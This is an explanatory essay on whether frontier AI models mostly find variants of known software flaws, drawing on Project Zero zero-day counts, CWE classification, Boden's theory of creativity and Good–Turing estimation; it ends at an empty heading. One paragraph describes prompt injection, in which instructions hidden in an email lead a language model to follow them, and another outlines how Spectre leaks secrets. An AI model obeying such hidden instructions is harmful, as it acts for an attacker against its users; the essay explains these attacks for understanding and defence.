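# Are Frontier AI Models Mostly Finding Variants, and What Follows for Forecasting?

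## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In 2026 such models found thousands of security flaws in software and solved open problems in mathematics. Observers disagree about what kind of achievement this is, and some hold that the models mostly find variants, meaning new instances of things that people had already worked out. Whether they are right matters for forecasting, because a good record on familiar problems may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

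The idea took shape in computer security, where researchers were searching by hand for variants of known flaws long before AI. They call this variant analysis. Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, applied an AI system to the task. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (Google Project Zero, 2024), the post that announced the system's first real find, gives two reasons for this choice. Attackers kept exploiting close relatives of flaws that vendors had already fixed. Variant analysis also seemed "a better fit for current LLMs" (large language models) than open-ended research, because an old flaw supplies a definite hypothesis that a similar mistake probably exists elsewhere in the code. The team therefore gave the system recent changes to a database program, along with the programmers' notes on them, and asked it to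 find related problems that might remain.

Chris Rohlf made the point more broadly in *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, an August 2025 article for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Rohlf wrote that most of the security flaws people discover each year are variants or instances of known patterns, and that wholly new classes of flaw are uncommon. Critics complain that language models lack creativity and mostly reflect their training text, but Rohlf argued that this "can be a strength" for some security work. The article gives no figures for how common variants or new classes are.

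### How models learn

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the model goes through an enormous body of text and computer code, predicting at each point what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. After trillions of these steps, the numbers encode a great deal of grammar, fact and programming practice, along with many published accounts of how people broke into software.

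Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and the algorithm makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. This works best where answers are easy to check, as with sums or programs that can be run against tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies mathematics, coding and science as the fields where the newer "reasoning systems" improved most.

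Pretraining favours what people have already written, which makes variants more likely. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever works, which could include a method that nobody wrote down, but the model has to produce that method at least occasionally before the algorithm can strengthen it.

As of December 2026, frontier models usually work as agents, which means they read files, run tools and use the results to choose their next step, sometimes for many hours. Agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also find serious flaws in heavily tested software, and models have proved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

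Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A high score can be misleading if the problems or their answers were in the training data, which is called contamination. Even without contamination, a model that does well on problems from the same source as its training problems (in-distribution) may not do well on problems from a different source (out-of-distribution).

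### Flaws, patches and records

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone break its security. Suppose a program reserves space for a twenty-letter name and never checks the length. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra letters carefully may be able to take control of the program. A vulnerability class is a kind of mistake, and this one, writing past the end of a reserved space, has thousands of instances. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, or has not fixed, when someone finds or uses it.

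A patch is a change to the program that removes a vulnerability. Rohlf warns against patches that block one attack route without fixing the root cause. Such patches leave variants behind, which is one reason searching near old flaws turns up more vulnerabilities.

Once a flaw becomes public, it normally receives a record in the international catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), with an identifying number, the affected product and a short description. AI has put this system under strain. According to the opening remarks in the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026), AI-enabled discovery is changing the speed and scale of vulnerability information. But each record stands for one flaw, whether that flaw repeats a thirty-year-old mistake or is the first of its kind, so the number of records measures the volume of flaws but not their novelty.

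In the strict sense, a "variant" is a flaw that shares its root cause or code pattern with a particular flaw someone has already reported. Two programs can both write past the end of a reserved block of memory for unrelated reasons, in which case their flaws belong to the same class but are not variants of each other. Rohlf's phrase "variants or instances" includes both cases. It covers nearly every flaw if read loosely and fewer if read strictly, though the number it covers on the strict reading is an empirical question.

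### Three claims that often travel together

Someone who says that AI "only finds variants" may mean any of three claims. The task claim is that most of what models do well consists of variants. The process claim is that models succeed by matching a problem to patterns they learned in training. The limits claim is that models fail where no known pattern exists.

These claims are easy to confuse. After reading the Big Sleep post, the programmer Simon Willison summed up its lesson as "LLMs are great at pattern matching" (Willison 2024), which is the process claim. The Big Sleep team had written about which task suited the models. The reason it gave, that a starting point removes ambiguity, would also apply to a human researcher, so the benefit of a hint is not evidence of how the models do the work that follows.

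By 2026 the process claim was common in security. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a researcher's blog post from that spring, traces the agents' skill to the write-ups, papers and conference talks they learned from. Thomas Ptacek, who spent fifteen years finding flaws professionally, offered a more careful version in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), writing that vulnerabilities are found through "pattern-matching bug classes and constraint-solving for reachability and exploitability". Besides recognising a suspicious line of code, the finder has to show that an attacker can reach it. That means working out which inputs lead the particular program to that line, which earlier flaws don't reveal. A vulnerability can therefore belong to an old class and still take a good deal of new reasoning to find.

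Ptacek also reports a form of the limits claim. An unnamed researcher agreed that agents will produce working zero-days in practically everything, but regarded these as "variations on well-documented themes". This person pointed out that much technique is not documented at all, and that it remains to be seen whether agents can reproduce any of it. This is a doubt rather than a finding, and it is a narrow one, because somebody already knows the undocumented techniques. An agent that failed to reproduce them would have shown that it depends on written sources, not that it is unable to invent. Ptacek answered that most such work isn't new science anyway, and that the findings with the most impact tended to be the boring ones. That may well be right, and it is a good reason to take the task claim seriously as a matter of economics, but it has no bearing on the limits claim.

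For people, the task claim can be true while the limits claim is false. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009, in *Computer Models of Creativity*) observes that even Crick and Watson, who worked out the structure of DNA, spent most of their time exploring ground that their rare breakthroughs had opened up. A tally of their working days would have shown mostly routine science, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that they could do nothing else.

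Small numbers make the same inference unreliable in software. A program might have 100 undiscovered flaws, 98 of them variants and two unlike anything on record. If a searcher who is equally good at finding both kinds finds 50 flaws, the chance that all 50 are variants is (50 × 49) / (100 × 99), or about one in four. Finding only variants is therefore weak evidence that a searcher cannot find the other kind. Testing the limits claim requires giving the model problems that fit no known pattern.

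The process claim is hard to test for a different reason, because "pattern" can be defined narrowly or broadly. If it means a specific snippet of faulty code, experimenters can change the snippet and check whether the model still finds the flaw. But a broad definition, such as "one part of the program trusts a value that another part should have checked", covers an enormous range of flaws, including many that experts would call original. Hardly any result could count against the claim under that definition. Any test therefore needs an agreed measure of how much a problem differs from earlier ones.

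### A scale of novelty

Four steps are enough for most purposes, and a kitchen supplies an example of each.

1. Same problem with new details. A cook who makes pancakes for four makes them for six.
2. Harder instance of a known kind. A cook who has only baked single sponges bakes a five-tier wedding cake. The method is familiar, but there are many more steps, and an early mistake can ruin the later ones.
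3. Recombination. A cook who can poach eggs, and who separately knows how to make tomato sauce, poaches eggs in the sauce without ever having seen the dish.
4. New strategy. A cook for whom cooking has always meant heat cures raw fish in lime juice.

The pancakes are a variant. So is the wedding cake, as long as the old method needs only small changes.

The scale owes much to Boden, who distinguishes three forms of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules that define the space. Boden's example is benzene. Chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, and Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop that rule to propose a ring.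 In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares exploration to turning off the motorway onto a side road already on the map, and the deepest transformations to re-routing the motorway.

Recombination corresponds to the combinational form of creativity, and a new strategy corresponds roughly to the transformational form. Harder instances fall under exploration, though exploration also covers much more than that. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in a game of Go as exploratory. The move followed the rules of the game, yet it is a standard example of machine originality.

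Boden did not intend the three forms of creativity to be ranked by difficulty. In 2009 Boden thought the combinational form, which is the easiest for people, was the hardest for AI because good combinations draw on a vast store of knowledge about the world that no program then had. Language models have since acquired something like that store, so the combinational form may no longer be the hardest for AI. Boden also concedes that no sharp line separates exploring a space from transforming it. Any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change was superficial.

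Novelty also depends on who the idea is new to. The cook in the example may have invented the method of curing fish in citrus juice, even though people have used it for centuries. Boden calls an idea P-creative if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative if nobody had it before. For a language model, "new to the person" becomes "absent from the training data", which outsiders can rarely check. Absence from the published record is safer evidence, but most human experts seldom meet that standard.

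Mathematics gives cleaner examples than cookery. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark based on Boden's three types that pairs training problems with test problems. For exploration, a model trains on counting the rectangles inside an octagon and is then tested on a twelve-sided figure. For combination, it trains on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, on finding the roots of polynomials, and is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

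In the training problem of the transformational pair, the model counts the five-letter words that a small supply of letters allows by going through the cases one at a time. In the test, it must count the words of length *n* when there are *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters, and going through cases is no longer feasible. Without the supply limit there would be 3ⁿ words. Only the three words that repeat a single letter *n* times break the limit, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. The arithmetic is easier than in training, but the method changes from counting the permitted words to subtracting the forbidden ones. This trick is in many textbooks, so a model that uses it may have recalled it from pretraining.

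Outside such purpose-built problems, placing a piece of work on the scale takes human judgement, and people's judgements agree fairly well. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, had three annotators grade 300 attempts at machine-learning competitions, mostly by AI agents, on a five-point scale from "Routine" to "Transformational". Adjusting one setting counted as routine, while replacing a single model with a carefully tested group of models counted as exploratory. The annotators' agreement was 0.72 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

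Bhushan and colleagues then used GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, to grade how far each solution was from the nearest of the hundreds or thousands that people had published for the same competition. Agents running on GPT-5 averaged 1.42 out of 4, compared with 0.74 for solutions by people at gold-medal level, but only about 21% of the agents' runs reached medal standard. The scores are evidence against the crudest version of the process claim, that agents can only copy what people have done. But 1.42 is in the lower half of the scale, and the extra distance did little to improve the agents' results. Among human medallists, originality rose with medal level, from bronze to silver to gold.

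## How often a new software flaw is a variant of an old one

Since mid-2014, Project Zero has kept a public list of zero-days that attackers were caught using. Maddie Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* identifies the entries from that year that were closely related to already public vulnerabilities. Project Zero calls these entries variants.

A patch should be both correct, meaning it closes the vulnerability completely, and comprehensive, meaning it applies the fix everywhere the code needs it. Variants appear when a patch falls short of this standard, or when a later change removes the patch.

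The simplest kind of variant comes from an incomplete patch. For example, the iPhone's display code mishandled a size value. The patch rejected sizes above a maximum but set no minimum, and attackers were exploiting that gap in the first half of 2022 (Stone, 2022).

Later changes to software can also undo a fix. The developers of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 but reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it in 2022.

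A variant can also be the same mistake in a different place. Apple and Microsoft both inherited font-handling code from Adobe decades ago. In 2014 Microsoft received a report that one operation in its copy failed to reject negative numbers. Six years later, attackers exploited the same oversight in a different operation in Apple's copy. Stone counted this as a variant, but conceded that by the norms of the time Apple might not have been expected to act on a report about Microsoft's software.

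Some zero-days are even less new than variants, because developers already knew about the exact flaw. Linux developers discussed one such flaw in 2016 and wrote a patch for it, but nobody submitted the patch. The flaw stayed in Linux until July 2021, and by then attackers had used it against Android phones.

### The counts

Google published three variant counts, and the last comes from Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023).

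| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% | 12–45% |
| First half of 2022 (to 15 June) | 18 | at least 9 | 50% | 29–71% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% | 28–57% |

The last column is a Wilson interval, a standard way to show how far a share in a small sample may lie from the long-run rate. For a share *p* among *n* cases, the two ends of the interval are

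(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The intervals for 2020 and 2022 overlap a good deal. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, chance alone would still produce a gap this wide about one time in five, so the apparent rise from 25% to 41% may not be a rise at all.

The two rows for 2022 are not separate evidence either, because all nine variants from June are among the 17 in the full-year list. The other 23 zero-days in that list included eight variants, or 35%.

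The true uncertainty is wider than the intervals, because the formula treats every zero-day as an independent draw and in practice they come in clusters. The Internet Explorer flaw on the 2020 list was the fourth of its type that attackers had used in about two years, and Google attributed all four to the same group. Eight of the 17 variants in 2022 were related to zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021.

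Google offered four possible reasons for the higher share in 2022. Attackers may have been using more variants, or vendors may have been patching less thoroughly. But defenders may have become better at recognising variants, or at catching the attacks that used them. Google thought the rise was probably due to a mixture of these.

For 2021 there is a judgement about novelty but no count of variants. Stone wrote in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* that only two of the year's 58 zero-days stood out as novel. The other 56 were not necessarily variants, because a zero-day failed to stand out if it followed familiar bug patterns, targeted familiar parts of the software and used familiar methods of attack, whether or not it had a particular predecessor.

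Much of the novelty in the two exceptions lay in what the attackers did with the flaws, which were not new kinds of mistake. One attack began with a classic arithmetic error in code that reads PDF files, but the reviewers were impressed by the exploit, which built a small working computer out of the logical operations in an image format. The other escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off area meant to contain an attack, using only logic errors instead of the usual memory errors. This kind of novelty is hard to count. Only five of the 58 zero-days had a publicly available exploit sample, so there may have been more inventive work that outsiders never saw.

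Google's variant counts appear to end with 2022. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) covered 97 zero-days from 2023, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) covered 90 from 2025, but neither gives a number for variants. Press coverage of the review for 2024 focuses on types of flaw, and SiliconANGLE (2025) lists the most common, starting with the use of memory after a program has freed it.

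The nearest later measure, for 2025, is also a breakdown by kind of flaw, with memory errors making up roughly 35% of the total. It can't replace the missing count of variants, because two flaws of the same kind aren't necessarily variants of each other.

The report on 2023 raised the total for 2022 from 41 to 62 after Google merged its records with those of Mandiant, its security subsidiary, so the share of variants for that year is uncertain. If the original 41 are all among the 62, the share could fall as low as 27%, if none of the 21 additions was a variant, or rise as high as 61%, if all of them were.

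### Repeated mistakes in ordinary code

The zero-days that attackers exploit are a tiny sample of all software flaws. Broader studies of code cover far more cases, but they define a repeat in different ways.

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, studied the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One of their examples is a routine that sets up a queue of tasks. The routine can fail and return nothing, so code that calls it should check the result. The kernel calls it in more than 197 places, some of which lack the check, and the patch history contains 16 separate fixes for this omission. Typically, someone fixed the instance they had run into and left the others.

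To collect such mistakes, the team read 1,910 patches by researchers who had published studies of kernel flaws. They counted a pattern as recurring if at least two patches corrected the same misuse of the same piece of code. The 80 recurring patterns covered 850 patches, or 45%. Counting one patch in each pattern as the original leaves 770 repeats, or 40% of all the patches.

That is very close to Google's figure for 2022, but the agreement is partly luck. Several of the studies behind the patches used tools built to find one type of mistake, which tend to produce batches of similar fixes. On the other hand, the team excluded 1,021 patches as out of scope, including fixes for badly designed interactions between parallel tasks and for problems spread across many functions. Some of those may also have been repeats.

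Among the 889 patches that did fit the study's scope, only 39 had no partner, so 96% belonged to a recurring pattern. That percentage can't be applied to all flaws, because the scope included only mistakes simple enough to state as a rule about one piece of code.

The team then used BugStone, a system that combines a conventional code scanner with a language model, to look for more violations of 135 such rules. The scanner found 148,664 places in the kernel where a rule might apply, and the model flagged 22,568 of them as violations. People checked 400 of these flags at random and confirmed 246, which would mean about 14,000 of the flagged places are real violations.

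Not all of the 246 are security flaws. They include 85 errors in the type of a number or other value, and some problems that merely slowed the system down. (A follow-up paper describes all 246 as "true vulnerabilities", which is stronger than the original finding.) The scan is good evidence that a great many repeats remain in the kernel, but it can't show what share of the remaining flaws are repeats, because it searched only for repeats.

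The follow-up, *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to many programs and languages. The team turned 2,662 publicly recorded flaws into 1,757 detection rules, then merged overlapping rules until 1,033 remained. The share of flaws that count as repeats depends heavily on how broadly a pattern is defined. By a rough calculation from these totals, if each flaw supported exactly one rule, 905 of the flaws (34%) would count as repeats before the merging and 1,629 (61%) after it.

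The same team tested the rules on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library. Later releases fixed 64 flaws that the researchers could locate in the old code. Using the rules and a small language model, the system reported a problem in the right function for 33 of them, or 52%. This is probably the most direct estimate of the share of flaws in new code that rules drawn from past mistakes can find, but it may be too high. The rules came from flaws published between 2022 and 2026, which could include some of the 64. The system may also have flagged the right function without identifying the right flaw inside it.

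A much looser definition counts a flaw as a variant if the same package has already had to patch a flaw of that class. *X.js* (2026) collects flaws in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser. Of 278 security advisories from 2026, 125 (45%) met this definition, compared with at most 10% in each year through 2024.

One package, openclaw, accounts for 50 of the 125. Without it, the share is 75 out of 222, or 34%, which is still a large increase. But the repeats may involve unrelated code, so they need not be variants in Project Zero's sense. Audits that find a group of related flaws at once would also raise the figure. AI-assisted searching may explain part of the increase, but the data in *X.js* can't establish that.

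### Reasons to distrust the figures

A zero-day gets onto Google's list only if somebody detects the attack and makes it public. Stone asked whether the same bug patterns keep appearing "because that's what we know how to detect", but had no answer. The list had gaps. Between mid-2014 and the end of 2021, it contained only two zero-days in messaging apps, which are obvious targets, and none in cloud services. If unfamiliar flaws are harder to detect, variants make up a smaller share of all zero-days in use than of those listed.

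Attackers also have no reason to be original when something easier works. The group that exploited the four Internet Explorer flaws used the same method of attack every time, so it could replace each flaw with a new variant. This probably makes variants more common among the flaws that attackers use than among all the flaws that exist. If so, the statistics are a fair guide to what attackers need but a poor guide to which flaws remain undiscovered.

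Analysts judge whether a flaw is a variant only after it has been found. They can then search years of records for something similar, and will sometimes find a resemblance that would not have helped anyone beforehand. They can also miss a variant because its predecessor is obscure.

Google's own lists show some of this uncertainty. For one Android flaw on Pixel phones, the June 2022 list identified the predecessor as the same bug in another part of Linux, while the full-year list named a different flaw that attackers had used in 2021. Stone also acknowledged that one of the two predecessors listed for a 2020 Chrome flaw was debatable.

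Careful procedure reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that took several patches to fix, three researchers classified each case independently, then discussed disagreements until they agreed. They still warned that they might have misjudged some causes because they had not developed the software themselves. Google's reviews name the pairs of flaws, so outsiders can check the pairings, but the reviews don't measure how often independent judges would agree.

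Even a perfect count of variants would not show how anyone found them. An attacker may have started from the old flaw or found the new one without knowing about the old one. The counts are therefore evidence about the task claim, that most of the work consists of variants, but they are almost no help in judging the process claim about how a searcher succeeds.

### What share is plausible

In the full-year counts for 2020 and 2022 combined, 23 of 65 zero-days were variants. That is 35%, with an interval of about 25 to 48%. Given the uncertainties that could push the share up or down, "roughly a quarter to a half" is about as precise as the evidence allows. This estimate applies to the zero-days that defenders caught in those two years.

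This is a lot of repetition for attacks that many people imagine to be the most advanced, but it is far from "nearly all". Rohlf's "variants or instances" can still cover most new flaws, but only if many of them are instances with no close predecessor. A searcher who only followed up particular earlier flaws would have missed at least half of the zero-days on Google's lists for 2020 and 2022.

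## How rarely a new class of flaw appears

A flaw that doesn't closely resemble any earlier one can still belong to a known class. Someone who knew every class could therefore find far more flaws than someone who only looked for ones similar to those already reported. How many more depends on how often a flaw fits no known class.

The standard list of classes is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The list grew out of a project that sorted more than 1,500 vulnerability records into about 290 types, according to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*. The first public draft appeared in March 2006. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced in October 2026, has 1,477 entries, of which 956 are weaknesses. Most of the others organise the list or mark items MITRE has retired.

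### How a flaw gets its class

The list is a hierarchy with four main levels. From most to least abstract, they are Pillar, Class, Base and Variant. MITRE distinguishes them partly by how many aspects of a mistake an entry describes, such as the program's behaviour or the resource it mishandles. A Class entry typically covers one or two aspects, while a CWE Variant covers three to five and usually refers to a particular language or technology. Unlike a variant in Project Zero's sense, a CWE Variant does not depend on a particular earlier flaw.

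Take the program that reserves space for a twenty-letter name and never checks the length. If the space is on the stack, an area of memory for work in progress, the flaw has this line of ancestors:

| Level | Entry | Mistakes it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CWE Variant | Stack-based Buffer Overflow | Writing outside a reserved space on the stack |
| Base | Out-of-bounds Write | Writing outside a reserved space anywhere in memory |
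| Class | Improper Restriction of Operations within the Bounds of a Memory Buffer | Reading or writing outside a reserved space |
| Class | Incorrect Access of Indexable Resource | Going outside the range of anything with numbered positions |
| Pillar | Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime | Mishandling any resource between its creation and its disposal |

The organisation that publishes a CVE record, often the software's maker, can attach a CWE entry to it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds entries to some records later, as do analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs. A record can have several entries or none. NVD analysts typically choose from a simplified set of 130 entries, and mark the record "Other" if none fits.

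These labels are often imprecise. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) covers 39,080 records from the year to June 2025. MITRE selected 9,468 of them (24%) for review because the class was too abstract or often misused, or because the description suggested a different one. Competent labellers can also disagree. In July 2026, NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) showed agreement on only 25 of 42 labels from VulnCheck, a security firm that publishes CVE records.

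### The most common classes are old

By the early 2000s, security researchers already knew about the five classes of flaw that top MITRE's latest annual ranking, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). MITRE ranks classes by multiplying a score for how often they occur by a score for how severe they are. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers through a website they trust, comes first. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a vulnerable website executes them, is second. The next three are forged requests from a logged-in user's browser, missing permission checks, and out-of-bounds writes.

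Six of the 25 classes were not in the 2024 top 25, but none was a new kind of flaw. Two had ranked 26th and 30th. The other four had no rank because MITRE's earlier method grouped them into broader classes or left them out.

The Top 25 classes received 28,336 labels, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). Since one record can have several labels, these classes cover at most 73% of the 39,080 records. Classes outside the Top 25 can also be familiar. For example, GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists 447 records for faulty checking of digital signatures and 444 for poorly protected passwords and other credentials.

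Attackers also rely on old classes of flaw. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to classes that have appeared in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Three of the ten most common classes would have met MITRE's 2007 definition of an "unforgivable" vulnerability, meaning a well-documented mistake with an obvious route of attack and a trivial exploit.

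### Why the list grows

New entries arrive in bursts. LimberDuck, a software project that publishes yearly counts, lists 533 entries for 2006, 94 for 2018 and 95 for 2020. Those three years account for 75% of the 964 entries it counted through early 2024.

The bursts reflect MITRE's choices about what to list, not waves of discoveries. MITRE launched the list in 2006, largely by writing down what people already knew. Most of the 2018 batch concerns code quality, such as source files that are too long. MITRE says such problems make vulnerabilities easier to introduce, but only indirectly. In 2020 MITRE extended the list to hardware, and one release that December added 20 hardware weaknesses and six software ones, by MITRE's count at the time.

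Outside the bursts, MITRE adds few new entries. LimberDuck counts nine in 2021, eight in 2022 and six in 2023. In 2025 MITRE added three weaknesses in one release and another in September, for unsafe settings in generative AI models (MITRE, 2025). The April 2026 release added none, but version 5.0 added 16 in October.

Even these figures count editorial changes along with new discoveries. One of the 16 covers chip designs that behave differently in simulation from the circuits that engineers produce from them. MITRE credits a working group with filling "an identified coverage gap", which suggests the problem was already known but had no entry. In Version 5.0, MITRE also made major changes to 1,179 existing entries and retired three. One of the three was "Insufficient Session Expiration", which means leaving users logged in for too long, a mistake that programmers still make.

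Changes in labelling can create an even stronger illusion of novelty. Cyentia's *The Evolving CVE Landscape*, a study sponsored by the security company F5, found that the number of distinct classes in a month's records rose from 20 to more than 130 in a decade. But NVD analysts originally used a list of 19 classes and got a much broader one in July 2016, according to NIST's *NVD CWE Slice Update*. Much of the apparent growth in variety therefore probably comes from the broader list.

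### Classes that were new when people found them

New classes do appear, such as format-string flaws, which became widely known in 1999 and 2000. Programs written in C often build messages from a template, in which markers show where to insert a name or number. Many programmers had used text from outsiders as the template. This seemed harmless until researchers realised that an attacker could supply the markers, including one that makes the program write a number into memory. A careful attacker could use this to take control of the program.

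Every part of this attack was already known. The careless habit was common, the manual described the dangerous marker, and attackers had been overwriting memory for years. The discovery was that these parts could be combined, which makes the attack a recombination.

Speculative-execution flaws are a harder case. A modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts that work early, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Designers had generally assumed that discarded work left nothing an attacker could use. In January 2018, researchers published two families of attack, Spectre and Meltdown, that disproved this.

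One form of Spectre works as follows.

1. The attacker repeatedly asks a program for valid items in a list, until the processor learns to expect that the program's range check will succeed.
2. The attacker asks for an item far outside the list. The processor guesses that the check will succeed again and reads a secret value from beyond the list.
3. Still working ahead, the processor uses the secret value to choose which piece of memory to load into its cache, a small and very fast store.
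4. The check fails and the processor discards the results, but the piece of memory stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times access to each possible piece. The fast one reveals the secret.

Spectre also has familiar parts. Processors had worked ahead for decades, researchers had already stolen encryption keys by timing caches, and reading beyond the end of a list is one of the oldest mistakes in software. Several teams reached the attacks independently in 2017, so the combination was within reach of experts at the time. But they had to drop an assumption on which chip designers had built generations of processors. That is close to what Boden means by transformation, so Spectre has a better claim than the format-string attack to being a new strategy.

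Prompt injection, from 2022, applied an old idea to a new target. Many applications send a language model their own instructions along with text from outside, such as an email to summarise. An attacker can hide instructions in the email, and the model may follow them. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, which also exploits a failure to keep commands apart from data. Prompt injection is harder to prevent. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the data to the database separately from the command, but language models have no equally strict separation.

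So a new class does not prove that its discoverer used a new strategy. This argument needs some caution, because people can break almost any invention into known parts once they have seen it. Someone who knew the parts of Spectre in 2016 would still have had to work out which ones to combine.

The catalogue also lagged well behind the discoveries. MITRE (2024) added one AI-related entry in November 2024, for prompt injection, two years after the attack got its name. In February 2024, six years after Spectre, version 4.14 added four entries on speculative execution and related techniques, which Cyber Security News' *CWE Version 4.14 Released* described as new classes for microprocessor security. The number of entries added in a year is therefore a poor measure of what researchers discovered that year.

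### Novelty depends on resolution

Whether Spectre was new depends on how finely one classifies flaws. At a coarse level, it was another way to expose secret information, and "Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor" is 20th in the Top 25. At a finer level, it was the first widely known example of its kind. At the finest level, every flaw is new, because each affected piece of code is unique.

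Jay Jacobs, a security data scientist, points out that one of MITRE's groupings assigns every CWE entry to one of 22 categories. These categories are so broad that almost nothing is new at that level, and nearly any future flaw will fit one of them.

How rarely a new class of flaw appears depends on how many aspects of a flaw are used to define its class. Suppose, for illustration, that each aspect has ten possible values. Two aspects give 10² = 100 combinations, so 40,000 flaws would average 400 per combination, and a new combination would be very rare. Five aspects give 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, so the same 40,000 flaws would leave at least 60,000 empty, and new combinations would appear often.

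Real counts shift in the same way. In MITRE's 2025 data, 219 records had the label for improper privilege management, which covers programs that give users or processes more power than they should have. Adding the narrower classes beneath it would have raised the total to 633. The class dropped out of the Top 25, but MITRE thinks the higher total would probably have kept it there.

How finely to divide flaws into classes depends on the purpose. For someone searching for flaws, a practical test is to count a flaw as new if knowing the existing classes would not have shown what to look for. Spectre was new by this test, because advice in 2017 to look for exposed information would not have led anyone to it. Another website that runs database commands typed into a form is not new, because searchers already know to look for that flaw. The Base and CWE Variant levels come closest to this standard,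 and MITRE recommends them for recording the root cause of a flaw.

### Estimating the chance of an unseen class

Once someone has chosen a resolution, a formula from the 1940s estimates how often new classes should appear. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague.

Suppose that *N* records contain *n*₁ classes that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next record belongs to a class not yet seen is

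*n*₁ / *N*.

This is because a record removed at random can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its class will be missing from the remaining records only if it was the sole member of that class, and the chance of picking such a record is *n*₁/*N*.

This follows from the algebra. If class *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that it occurs exactly once in *N* independent records is *Np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Summing over all classes gives the expected value of *n*₁. Dividing by *N* leaves the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the chance that a record belongs to a class absent from *N* − 1 others. With thousands of records, the difference between *N* − 1 and *N* hardly matters.

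Suppose that a year's 40,000 records include 60 classes seen only once. The estimate is 60/40,000, or 0.15%, which is about one record in 670. The estimate also depends on how finely classes are defined. It is 100% if every flaw counts as its own class, because *n*₁ then equals *N*, and zero if there are 22 broad categories that each contain many records.

The 0.15% figure could be too high for two reasons. A class absent from one year's records isn't necessarily new, since it may have been on the list since 2006. Labelling errors also create classes that appear only once. In NIST's check of VulnCheck's labels, one record was labelled 1282 (data in writable memory) where NIST chose 1284 (unchecked quantities), which looks like a typing error. Sixty such errors among 40,000 records could produce the whole estimate.

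The more serious problem for measuring discovery is that the labels undercount new kinds of flaw, because a labeller can only choose an entry that exists. A new kind of flaw goes under the nearest older entry or into "Other", so it can't be counted as a class seen once. Whoever labelled the first Spectre records in 2018, for example, had no dedicated entry to choose. Until 2025, MITRE's method for the Top 25 made this worse by moving every label outside the set of 130 to its nearest ancestor in the set, or dropping the label if it had none. Even in the 2025 data, 15% of the Top 25 labels were at the Class or Pillar level, which is broad enough to hide a new kind of flaw.

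The formula also assumes that future records come from the same source as past ones. New technology breaks that assumption. For example, nobody could have reported prompt injection before applications took prompts.

To see roughly how far these problems could raise the estimate, suppose, generously, that all 16 weaknesses added in October 2026 were new discoveries and that each accounted for 50 of a year's 40,000 records. That would make 800 records, or 2%. The true share is probably lower, because at least one of the 16 seems to have filled a known gap. If classes are defined about as narrowly as CWE entries, about 98% or more of recorded flaws probably belong to classes that people already know.

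### What a finder needs, and what people manage

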